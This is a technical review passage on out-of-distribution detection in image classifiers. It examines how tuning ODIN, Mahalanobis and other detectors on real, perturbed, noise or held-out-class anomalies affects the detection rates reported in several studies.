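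Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one collection of anomalies and tested it on others. The choice of tuning collection made little difference for most pairs, and they concluded that it seems unimportant. But when they tuned ODIN for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on cropped LSUN scenes, the share of resized Tiny ImageNet images it missed rose from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 41% that the plain softmax probability missed. ODIN has only two settings, and one of them hardly matters, so there are few ways to mistune it.

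### Fitting the layer weights

Lee and colleagues fit the layer weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from several numbers. It models the probability that an input is an anomaly as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_ℓ α_ℓ S_ℓ(x)))

The coefficients α_ℓ are the layer weights. Since the probability p(x) increases with the weighted sum, ranking inputs by either gives the same order. The constant b does not affect the ranking.

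The procedure follows *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), which used a different score, local intrinsic dimensionality, computed at each layer to detect adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to cause errors). In the paper's 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the score began to separate altered images from normal ones only in the last few layers. Lee and colleagues often found earlier layers more useful than the final one. The best layers evidently depend on the network, the score and the anomalies, which is a reason to fit the weights instead of fixing them in advance.

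Lee and colleagues argue that an ineffective layer does no harm because its weight will be close to zero. The fitting rule shows why this should happen. Let y_i be 1 if tuning example i is an anomaly and 0 if it is normal. Logistic regression minimises

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. At the minimum, every layer satisfies

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) S_ℓ(x_i) = 0

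The term p_i − y_i is the prediction error on example i, and the constant b makes these errors add up to zero. Suppose one layer has a weight of zero and the other weights are at their best values. If this layer's score is unrelated to the label and to the other scores, it is also unrelated to the errors. The positive and negative terms then nearly cancel, so the condition already holds almost exactly, and changing the weight would bring almost no improvement.

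A layer whose score can't separate normal images from anomalies by itself may still improve the combined score. Suppose the scores at two layers both rise with an image's contrast, but only the first layer's score also rises for anomalies. A negative weight on the second layer subtracts the effect of contrast, so the combined score separates anomalies more clearly than the first layer's score does. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

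Fitting also corrects for differences in scale. If each layer's scores follow a bell curve with the same variance σ_ℓ² for normal inputs and anomalies, and the layers are independent, the best weight is

α_ℓ = (mean anomalous score − mean normal score) / σ_ℓ²

Suppose one layer has 64 features and another has 512, and the features at both are Gaussian. The squared distance of a normal input from its class mean then averages 64 at the small layer, with a standard deviation of 11, and 512 at the large layer, with a standard deviation of 32. If anomalies score 34 higher on average at both layers, the difference is about three standard deviations at the small layer but only about one at the large layer. The formula gives the small layer eight times as much weight.

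If the scores follow bell curves, the small layer alone would catch 91% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the raw scores would reduce this to 64%, because the large layer contributes mostly noise. The fitted weights would catch 94%. The variances in the formula can be estimated from normal data alone, but the differences between the mean scores require anomalous examples.

### The tuning set and its assumption

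For each combination of training data and anomaly collection, Lee and colleagues used a tuning set of 1,000 normal images and 1,000 anomalies, separate from the test images. This is probably enough to fit the layer weights, since a 34-layer network has at most 34 of them, and Liang and colleagues found that ODIN's results became stable once the tuning set had more than about 1,000 images.

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights with nested cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the tuning set into parts, fits the weights on all but one part, measures detection on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. This allows a fair comparison of step sizes, and they tried 11, from 0 to 0.2. The nested version adds an outer split that keeps some images out of both the fitting and the choice of step size, so picking the best of the 11 doesn't inflate the final estimate.

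Cross-validation guards against settings that fit a particular 2,000 images by luck. It can't show whether the settings would work for another kind of anomaly, because every part of the tuning set contains the same kind.

For their main results, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on anomalies from the same collection as the test anomalies. They used house numbers to detect other house numbers, and scenes to detect other scenes. The reported detection rates therefore apply when the user already has about a thousand labelled examples of the kind of anomaly the detector will encounter. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may not exist in practice, and they tried tuning on adversarial images instead.

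Hsu and colleagues point out that this approach produces a new set of layer weights for each anomaly collection. The results for house numbers and for scenes therefore come from two different detectors. In deployment, a single detector normally has to handle every kind of anomaly.

Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019), in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, state that the method needs samples from the distribution of the test anomalies. They combined it with a way of retraining the network whose settings they could choose on synthetic images, without the test anomalies. But they tuned all the settings of the combined system on a mixture of normal images and anomalies, following Lee and colleagues, so the retraining settings also depended on the test anomalies.

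### What each part contributes

Lee and colleagues separately tested the effects of nudging and of combining layers, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the anomalies. They measured detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Chosen with anomalies | Detection rate (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | Nothing | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | Temperature, step size | 86.6 | 96.7 |
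| Mahalanobis, one layer | Nothing | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| With input nudging | Step size | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| With layer combination | Layer weights | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| With both | Step size, layer weights | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The one-layer score misses 45.5% of the house numbers. Nudging alone reduces this to 7.7%, layer combination alone to 8.5%, and the two together to 3.6%. Either addition removes most of the misses, so adding the other helps less.

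In this table, every detector that catches more than 55% of the house numbers has at least one setting chosen on house numbers. No row combines several layers with equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain from 54.5% to 91.5% comes from using more layers and how much from knowing which layers to favour for house numbers. The comparison between nudging and no nudging has the same problem, although the anomalies are used to choose only one number there.

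In wider tests, the full Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of two networks, three training sets and three anomaly collections per training set. Its detection rates ranged from 82.5% to 100%. The largest gain was on LSUN scenes with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where ODIN caught 41.2% and the Mahalanobis detector caught 91.4%. Both detectors had their settings tuned on the matching anomalies, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the Mahalanobis detector had more settings to adapt.

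Later results suggest that these 18 tests were fairly easy. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the Fisher–Rao distance, which compares whole distributions, including their spreads, and added a score based on the class outputs. With tuning on anomalies, they report an average detection rate 11.2% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' detector. The older detector's average on its original 18 tests was 94.7%, too high for an improvement of that size, so it must have done considerably worse on the tests that Gomes and colleagues used.

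### What labelled anomalies add

Suppose a detector has two layers and normal inputs score about (1, 1). Type A anomalies score about (5, 1), and type B anomalies about (1, 5). Each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tuning set contains only normal inputs and type A anomalies, the formula above gives a weight of 4/0.25 = 16 for the first layer and zero for the second.

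| Input | Layer scores | Weighted for type A | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 1) | 16 | 2 |
| Type A | (5, 1) | 80 | 6 |
| Type B | (1, 5) | 16 | 6 |

The weighted score catches type A anomalies easily, but a typical type B anomaly gets exactly the same score as a typical normal input. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 5% of type B anomalies, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. The plain sum catches practically all anomalies of both types.

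The choice of tuning anomalies causes this problem. If half of them were type A and half type B, the two layers would get equal weights by symmetry, and the fitted detector would rank inputs in the same order as the plain sum.

Including a useless layer barely hurts the plain sum when there are only two layers, but the loss is larger when there are many. If the network has ten layers and type A anomalies still stand out only at the first, the other nine add only noise, which raises the standard deviation of the sum to about 1.6. The plain sum then catches 81% of type A anomalies, while weights fitted on type A still catch nearly all of them. But the plain sum also catches 81% of anomalies that stand out just as much at a single other layer instead, and the fitted weights catch only 5% of these.

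Labels can also show that an unusually low score is a warning sign, as with the plain single-colour images that the Mahalanobis score often accepts. If a camera sometimes produces blank frames, a regression trained with labelled examples of them would put negative weights on the layers where those frames score low.

Negative weights make the detector more specialised. Suppose type A anomalies scored (5, 0.5) instead of (5, 1). The second layer would get a weight of −2. A typical normal input would then have a weighted sum of 14, while a typical type B anomaly would have a sum of 6, so the detector would rank type B anomalies as more normal than normal inputs.

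Tuning even on the right anomalies helps little if the underlying score barely separates them from normal inputs. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as anomalies. The plain softmax probability detected 15.9% of these anomalies, and ODIN, with its temperature and step size chosen for this test, detected 18.9%.

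## Why are representative anomalies scarce, and what does tuning on the wrong ones cost?

Supervised tuning works best when the tuning anomalies resemble those that appear in use. People who deploy a model rarely have such anomalies, and tuning on different ones can make a detector look much better in tests than it is in practice.

### Why a hospital lacks the right anomalies

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to find pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They used only scans without pacemakers, catheters or other support devices, so a scan that shows a pacemaker is an anomaly for these networks.

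A hospital could anticipate pacemakers, but it can't list everything else that might turn up, such as a new type of implant, a badly positioned patient or a corrupted file. Mondal and colleagues call such inputs "unknown unknowns" and for this reason describe the usual choice of tuning anomalies as ad hoc.

Whether an input is anomalous also depends on the model's training data. In another experiment, Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks only on men's scans, which made women's scans anomalous, though they would be normal for a network trained on both sexes. A hospital that retrains its network on broader data may therefore have to rebuild its tuning set, and a set built for one hospital's network may not suit another's.

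Some anomalies are too rare to collect in useful numbers. Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on 1,000 anomalies of each kind. If an artefact appears on one scan in 10,000, finding 1,000 examples would take about ten million scans. Research collections can also be short of anomalies. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran some of their tests on photographs of industrial parts, with 16 metal nuts and 18 pills with ink marks. If a detector catches 12 of 16 anomalies, its measured detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. Setting aside half of those 16 for tuning would leave eight for the test.

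Even common anomalies can take a lot of work to collect. CheXpert has a label for support devices, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found it unsatisfactory and needed to separate pacemakers from other devices, so they labelled half of the frontal scans by hand. For the later study, Anthony and colleagues sorted artefacts in 11,355 images by colour. Medical metadata do not record ink marks on the skin, so people have to find them by looking at the images. Privacy concerns also make medical images harder to pool across hospitals.

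Even a large collection of anomalies will cover only some of the possible kinds. Shafaei and colleagues make this point about the seemingly simple solution of giving the classifier an extra class for "none of these". Its designers would have to decide whether the class includes every possible grid of pixels or only natural photographs, and then represent all that variety with a finite sample, which Shafaei and colleagues argue is unworkable for realistic images. A tuning set has the same problem, since a thousand scans with pacemakers may not help detect a scan that someone loaded upside down.

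### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Shafaei and colleagues designed a test, first released in 2018, that uses one dataset of normal inputs and two of anomalies. The anomalies used for tuning come from a different collection than those used for testing.

The researchers first train any networks the method needs on the normal data. They then choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out normal inputs from the tuning anomalies. Finally, they measure accuracy on new normal inputs mixed with anomalies from the third dataset. Both groups count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

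For each method, Shafaei and colleagues repeated this with 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test on 46 pairs of datasets, with tuning and test anomalies from the same dataset. The images ranged from handwritten digits with 784 pixel values to photographs with 27,648, and some of the anomalies were pure noise.

The methods included thresholds on the top softmax probability and on ODIN's score, nearest-neighbour distances, and averages over several networks. Others trained networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct normal images, then flagged images that were reconstructed poorly. The most flexible method was an ordinary two-class network trained to tell normal images from the tuning anomalies. The methods did not include Mahalanobis scoring.

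The two-class network was almost perfect when the test anomalies came from the same dataset as the tuning anomalies. When they came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68% with both network designs that Shafaei and colleagues tried. If it still accepted nearly all normal inputs, it caught only about 36% of the new anomalies.

Methods that could adapt more to the tuning anomalies generally overestimated their accuracy the most. ODIN, which has only two settings besides its threshold, did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. A logistic regression on layer scores has more parameters to fit than ODIN but far fewer than a whole network, so it would probably fall between them, although these experiments can't confirm that.

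Part of the loss in such a test can come from the threshold alone. Suppose normal inputs score about 10 and the tuning anomalies (noise images) score about 30, each with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is halfway between, at 20. If the test anomalies score about 16 with the same spread, the detector catches only 2% of them, and its accuracy is 51%. The score still ranks them well above normal inputs, with an AUROC of 98%. A threshold set on normal inputs for 5% false alarms would be about 13.3 and catch 91% of the test anomalies.

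Setting the threshold on normal data would avoid this loss, but it can't fix a score that was fitted to the wrong anomalies. The two-class network has this problem because its training favours features that distinguish the tuning anomalies from normal data, and other anomalies may lack those features.

Shafaei and colleagues recommend that users who must tune on anomalies collect as wide a variety of them as possible and choose a method unlikely to overfit to those examples.

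### Rankings that change with the tuning set

Mondal and colleagues tested how much the choice of tuning anomalies affects the comparison between detectors. Using a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, they tuned several recent detectors on different anomaly collections from the OpenOOD benchmark. For each test collection, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of every detector's FPR@95 across the tuning sets. The results varied so much between tuning sets that the ranking of the detectors could change.

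Suppose, for example, that detector A misses 30% of the test anomalies after tuning on one collection and 45% after tuning on another, while detector B misses 38% in both cases. Detector A will look better than B in a paper that tunes on the first collection and worse in a paper that tunes on the second. Both measurements would be correct, but a hospital with a third collection couldn't tell from either one which detector to choose.

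Mondal and colleagues conclude that detectors with many settings are especially sensitive to the choice of tuning anomalies. Several detectors in their study reshape the activations of the last layer before computing the energy score. The simplest, ReAct, caps every activation at a limit τ, which is its only setting. Another, PLF, passes each activation through a function made of three straight segments, whose slopes, heights and breakpoints depend on seven numbers. Seven numbers can fit the tuning anomalies much more closely than a single limit can, but the closer fit helps only if later anomalies are similar. Shafaei and colleagues saw the same pattern with different methods.

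### The best layer depends on the anomaly

Each of these detectors works on one layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how the choice of layer affects Mahalanobis scoring, first with artificial artefacts. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish X-rays showing an enlarged heart from X-rays showing a collapsed lung. They held out 10% of the scans as normal test images and made the anomalies by adding an artefact at a random position in the same scans, so the two groups differed only in the artefact. They then computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, including each convolution, normalisation step and ReLU.

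The first artefact was a grey square that covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect. Detection worked better at earlier layers and poorly at the last hidden layer, which is the usual choice. Scores usually improved just after a ReLU.

The second artefact was a white ring, and its AUROC peaked at a different depth. Anthony and Kamnitsas also fitted layer weights to each artefact, and the best weights for one worsened detection of the other. The same thing happened in the two-layer example with type A and type B anomalies, but here it happened in a trained network.

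For the tests with real anomalies, they trained two sets of networks to detect pleural effusion. The anomalies were scans with pacemakers for one set and scans of women for the other. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, an older image network.

| Mahalanobis score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women's scans, ResNet-18 | Women's scans, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
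| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Several layers, equal weights | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Several layers, without the last hidden one | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer, found using the test anomalies | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

Scores from the last hidden layer detected anomalies only slightly better than chance, and in all four cases they did worse than the top softmax probability. Adding up scores from several layers improved detection, and leaving out the last hidden layer improved it further. Equal weights, unlike fitted ones, keep an ineffective layer in the sum.

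No combination in the table matches the best single layer, but finding that layer required the test anomalies. In the ResNet-18, the best layer came after the 51st operation for pacemakers and after the 44th for women's scans. In the VGG-16, the best positions were the 40th and 43rd operations, both in the deepest part of the network. The best layer changed with the type of anomaly, but these real anomalies are weaker evidence of a large shift than the squares and rings.

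### Separate detectors at several depths

Because no single weighting suited both artefacts, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running several detectors side by side. They divide the network into branches at the points where it reduces the resolution of the image, which gives four branches in both networks. The score for branch b is

S_b(x) = Σ_ℓ (S_ℓ(x) − m_ℓ) / s_ℓ, over all layers ℓ in branch b

Here m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer score on the training data. Dividing by s_ℓ stops any one layer from dominating, and estimating s_ℓ requires only normal data. Each branch has its own threshold, and the system flags an image if any branch score exceeds its threshold. An anomaly can therefore be flagged even if it stands out at only one depth.

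With the ResNet-18, the AUROC for pacemakers rose from 61.9% in the first branch to 76.1% in the fourth, slightly above the best single layer, while the third branch did best for women's scans. With the VGG-16, the fourth branch did best for both groups.

Four detectors can also raise more false alarms than one. If each flagged 5% of normal scans and their errors were independent, the system would flag 18.5%. Keeping the total at 5% would require each detector to flag only about 1.3%, which would make each one less sensitive.

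Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for four thresholds that worked well for pacemakers and women's scans together. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs accepted. The four-branch system reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a sum with fitted weights and 67.6% for one with equal weights.

They describe the 71.4% as an upper bound because they chose the thresholds using the same anomalies they tested on. Their remedy removes the need to fit layer weights but leaves four thresholds to set. A hospital could set them with normal data alone, for instance by giving each branch the same false-alarm rate, but the 71.4% doesn't apply to thresholds set that way.

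In the weighted sum, fitting the weights to the anomalies improved balanced accuracy by only half a point over equal weights. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that labelled anomalies may be much less valuable when one set of weights has to handle two kinds of anomaly.

### Anomalies that differ only in colour

Pacemakers and women's scans are clearly different kinds of anomaly, but Anthony and colleagues found that changing only the colour of an artefact can also affect whether it is detected. Anomaly detectors tended to miss artefacts that looked unlike the part of the image the classifier relies on.

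In one test, the classifier distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions, which are mostly reddish. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones. To check that colour, rather than some other difference between the photographs, was responsible, the researchers recoloured another artefact, the colour charts in some images. Most methods again detected charts in the colour of skin lesions more easily than black ones.

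They also changed the classifier's training images. The heart is bright in ordinary chest X-rays, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% AUROC. When they trained networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect by 4.3%. Because the squares were the same, this is direct evidence that the trained model affects which anomalies are hard to detect.

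Choosing tuning anomalies by eye is therefore risky. Black ink was harder to detect than red ink, even though red ink resembles a lesion and black ink doesn't, so a detector tuned on red ink may miss black ink. Such misses matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 points on images with purple ink.

The study covered 40 detection methods and 3,795 combinations of settings, and it also shows how much the settings matter. With the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-18, red ink was easier to detect than black at most layers, but results varied greatly between layers. One selection of layers hid the difference between colours and others reversed it, so a researcher who tested only those would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method. A user who chose a layer using red ink alone would not know how well it detects black ink.

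Even with the best settings Anthony and colleagues found for each method, AUROC was lower on average for artefacts with dissimilar colours. The average drop was 7.1 percentage points for methods that use inner layers and 1.5 points for methods that use the class outputs or the last hidden layer.

One result is more encouraging. Using images with colour charts, the researchers identified the five directions in the activations that responded most to an artefact's colour. When they removed these directions and tested the detectors on ink marks, the gap between colours became clearly smaller for several methods. Tuning on one kind of artefact can evidently help with another if the same property causes the misses. However, finding the directions required labelled artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours.

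### Why benchmarks still supply tuning anomalies

Papers still use benchmarks that provide anomalies for tuning, as Kim and Yoon did with MahaVar. According to Mondal and colleagues, OpenOOD provides Tiny ImageNet images for both CIFAR datasets and OpenImage-O images for ImageNet.

A paper from October 2026 illustrates how settings remain even in a method designed to need very little data. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the last hidden layer's activations by e^r before computing the energy score, where

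r = (sum of all |z_i|) / (sum of the |z_i| above their p-th percentile) − λA

The z_i are the activations. The ratio is high when the activity is spread over many of them, which is more typical of normal images. A is the fraction of the contributions to the top class's output that lower it. If the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −2, then A = 2/10 = 0.2. Anomalies tend to have a higher A, so subtracting λA reduces their scaling factor more.

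The formula needs no training data, but someone has to choose p and λ. Kim and colleagues varied λ on six ImageNet networks. With four, the AUROC rose with λ and then changed little. With the other two, it peaked at a moderate λ and then declined, most noticeably when the anomalies were photographs of textures. Where it peaks depends on how anomalies score, so a user can't find the peak from normal data alone. The paper follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, and if a user sets p and λ with that benchmark's tuning images, the method still depends on anomalies.

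Tuning every detector on the same set of anomalies makes their results easier to compare. If researchers each collected their own tuning anomalies, a new detector might score best simply because its inventors had found a better collection. In the CIFAR tests, the benchmark also keeps the tuning classes out of the test, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising objects it was tuned on.

The protocol is stricter than Lee and colleagues' practice of tuning a new detector for each test collection. A CIFAR-10 detector tuned on Tiny ImageNet also has to detect handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For these collections, the benchmark closely resembles Shafaei and colleagues' three-dataset test because the tuning and test anomalies come from different sources.

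But the protocol tests only one tuning set for each kind of normal data, and this set has advantages that users can't count on. Some of the test images come from the same collection as the tuning images. Mondal and colleagues add that the benchmark's tuning sets were selected because they work well for tuning. Selecting a set on that basis requires some knowledge of the anomalies the detector will face, which users lack.

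Reporting each detector's results over several tuning sets would show how much its score depends on which set is used. Shafaei and colleagues did this systematically, but it took more than 10,000 experiments. A benchmark with a single tuning set, such as Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, can show which detector does best after tuning on that set. The ranking might be different for a hospital that has only 16 unusual X-rays to tune on, or none.

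## Can artificial anomalies replace real ones?

Someone without real anomalies can tune a detector on artificial ones. How well this works depends on whether the settings that best detect the artificial anomalies also detect the real ones. In some published tests, tuning on artificial anomalies barely hurt detection, while in others it cut the detection rate by more than half.

### Noise, perturbed images and held-out classes

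Noise images are the easiest artificial anomalies to make. Mondal and colleagues draw every pixel value independently from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255, and move any value outside the range to the nearer end. They use standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128. With a standard deviation of 32, nearly all values stay within the range and the image looks like grey static. With a standard deviation of 128, about a third of the values become exactly 0 or 255, which gives a much harsher pattern. These images contain no objects or surfaces, so they are far anomalies for any classifier of photographs.

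Perturbed images start from normal ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to produce adversarial examples, changes an image x of class y to

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Because ε is small, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

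A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so tiny changes add up. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and the gradient averages 0.1 in size, the loss rises by about 3. The loss is usually −log of the true class's probability, in which case a probability of 90% falls to about 4%.

Mondal and colleagues use ε values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They count the altered images as anomalies because the change moves them into a region where training images are rare, even though a person would usually see no difference. Lee and colleagues' detector makes the same kind of change to an input, but to bring it closer to the nearest class.

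Using held-out classes as artificial anomalies requires retraining the network. Photographs of cats are normal for a network trained on cats, but they become anomalies if it is retrained without them. They are near anomalies because they come from the same collection as the remaining training data and differ mainly in their subject.

### Tuning layer weights on perturbed images

Lee and colleagues tuned their detector's layer weights and nudge size twice for each test, once on real anomalies from the test collection and once on FGSM versions of normal images. They concluded that the detector can be tuned on normal data alone "while maintaining its performance". The table shows their detection rates, in per cent, at a 5% false-alarm rate. SVHN is the collection of house numbers.

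| Normal data | Anomalies | DenseNet, real | DenseNet, perturbed | ResNet, real | ResNet, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 95.0 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.6 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 56.6 |
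| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 94.1 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The conclusion holds for most of the DenseNet results but not for the ResNet. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the two detection rates differed by at most two percentage points. In five others, tuning on perturbed images lowered the rate by 20 to 50 points. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector missed 8.1% of house-number images after tuning on real ones and 58.1% after tuning on perturbed images.

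The average is misleadingly good because it includes the networks trained on SVHN. Photographs are so different from house numbers that the plain softmax probability already detected 69% to 80% of the photographs, so tuning had less room to improve detection. In the 12 comparisons with CIFAR networks, the average detection rate fell from 92.5% to 80.1%.

Tuning on perturbed images can be better than not tuning. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the last-layer Mahalanobis score detected 54.5% of house numbers without tuning. The full detector detected 75.8% when tuned on perturbed images and 96.4% when tuned on house numbers, so tuning on perturbed images achieved about half of the improvement achieved by tuning on house numbers. Lee and colleagues did not report results for a detector with equal layer weights, which might have improved detection as much as tuning on perturbed images without using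 any anomalies.

They also claim that their Mahalanobis detector, tuned on perturbed images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real anomalies. By detection rate, this is true in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The three exceptions all have house numbers as the anomalies. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, ODIN caught 62.7% of them, compared with 41.9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

ODIN was no safer when tuned the same way. Its average detection rate over the 18 comparisons fell from 72.0% with real anomalies to 60.9% with perturbed images. On house numbers with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it fell to 12.2%, below the 20.3% for the plain softmax probability. ODIN reduces to the plain softmax probability when its temperature is 1 and its step size is zero, and Lee and colleagues included both values in their search. Tuning on perturbed images therefore chose a worse setting than one already in the search.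 ODIN had performed fairly well when tuned on the wrong real photographs, but these results show that having only two settings doesn't protect a detector from every kind of mistuning.

### Tuning on held-out classes

Mondal and colleagues propose a method that makes tuning anomalies from the training set itself. It has five steps.

1. Choose M classes at random, set them aside and train a network on the remaining classes. Do this N times with different random choices, which gives N networks.
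2. For each network, draw S tuning sets. Each contains images from the remaining classes, labelled normal, and images from the withheld classes, labelled anomalous.
3. Search for the detector settings φ with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
4. Repeat this for several values of M. Measure the best settings for each M again on freshly drawn tuning sets, and keep the M with the highest result.
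5. Use the chosen settings with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

The quantity maximised in the third step is

A(φ | M) = (1/NS) Σ_i Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j)

Averaging over splits matters because a single split can be unusual. If the withheld CIFAR-10 class is "truck", the network is still trained on "automobile", so the withheld images will resemble its training data much more than if the class were "frog". Settings tuned on one split might suit only that split.

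Mondal and colleagues search for φ using Bayesian optimisation. After each trial, this method updates a statistical model of how the AUROC depends on the settings, then uses the model to choose which settings to try next. A simple grid search would be impractical for PLF, the detector with seven settings, because trying ten values for each setting would mean ten million combinations.

If M, the number of withheld classes, is small, the tuning anomalies have little variety, but if it is large, the retrained networks differ too much from the one in use. The researchers tried withholding one to five classes on CIFAR-10 and 50 to 300 on ImageNet.

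The last step assumes that settings tuned on one set of networks will suit another. Settings carry over more easily when they don't depend on the scale of the activations. VRA, for example, changes the activations before computing the energy score. It sets those below a lower limit to zero, adds a constant to those in the middle and caps the rest at an upper limit. Mondal and colleagues express both limits as percentiles of the activations on normal data. A limit at the 70th percentile can then carry over to a network whose activations are twice as large, although the added constant can't carry over.

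### How the three kinds compare

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors on noise, perturbed images and held-out classes, then tested them on real anomalies. ReAct, nearest neighbours and ASH have one setting each, VRA has three and PLF has seven. ASH's setting is the percentile below which it changes activations to zero.

With CIFAR-100 images as the anomalies, VRA on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on perturbed images and 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes. Noise was clearly worse, but the difference between the other two was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The next table gives averages of the published AUROC values, in per cent, over six collections of anomalies for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50.

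| Detector | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, perturbed | CIFAR-100, held-out | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, perturbed | ImageNet, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

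Held-out classes gave the best averages for both VRA and PLF, the detectors with several settings. The margin over perturbed images was about one or two points in this table. The margin was much larger for PLF on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, where held-out classes averaged 87.1% and perturbed images 80.3%.

For the detectors with one setting, no kind of artificial anomaly was consistently best. ReAct did best with held-out classes on CIFAR-100 but with noise on ImageNet. ASH did slightly better with perturbed images on both datasets. The choice made almost no difference to nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100.

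On ImageNet, however, nearest neighbours performed much worse when tuned on noise than when tuned on perturbed images. Its AUROC for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, was 63.8% with noise and 86.4% with perturbed images. A likely reason is that noise is too easy to detect. If almost every value of k separates noise from photographs perfectly, the search has no basis for choosing among them and may select one that works badly on harder anomalies. The same problem would explain why VRA's results on CIFAR-10 varied so much when it was tuned on noise, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs in the CIFAR-100 test.

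Noise was useful for some far anomalies. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, it gave VRA an AUROC of 96.0% on photographs of textures, compared with 92.8% for held-out classes. On the near anomalies in SSB-Hard, held-out classes did better, with 70.7% compared with 64.4% for noise. With ReAct on ImageNet-200, noise was also best on all three far collections, and held-out classes were best on both near ones.

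The paper's text says held-out tuning gave the best PLF result on all five ImageNet collections with the ResNet-50, but its results table shows noise ahead on textures and OpenImage-O. The paper also presents noise as the only earlier attempt to tune without a chosen set of real anomalies, and adversarial perturbations as new for this purpose. But Lee and colleagues, whom it cites for the Mahalanobis score, had already tuned on such perturbations in 2018.

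The rule for choosing the number of withheld classes also has a weakness. It picks the number with the highest AUROC on artificial anomalies, but that AUROC may be high only because those anomalies were easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, the reported settings for ASH, PLF and nearest neighbours match those obtained with ten withheld classes. Of the four numbers tried, ten gave the lowest average AUROC on real anomalies, or tied for the lowest, for all three detectors. The best number would have raised that average by only about 0.9 points in each case.

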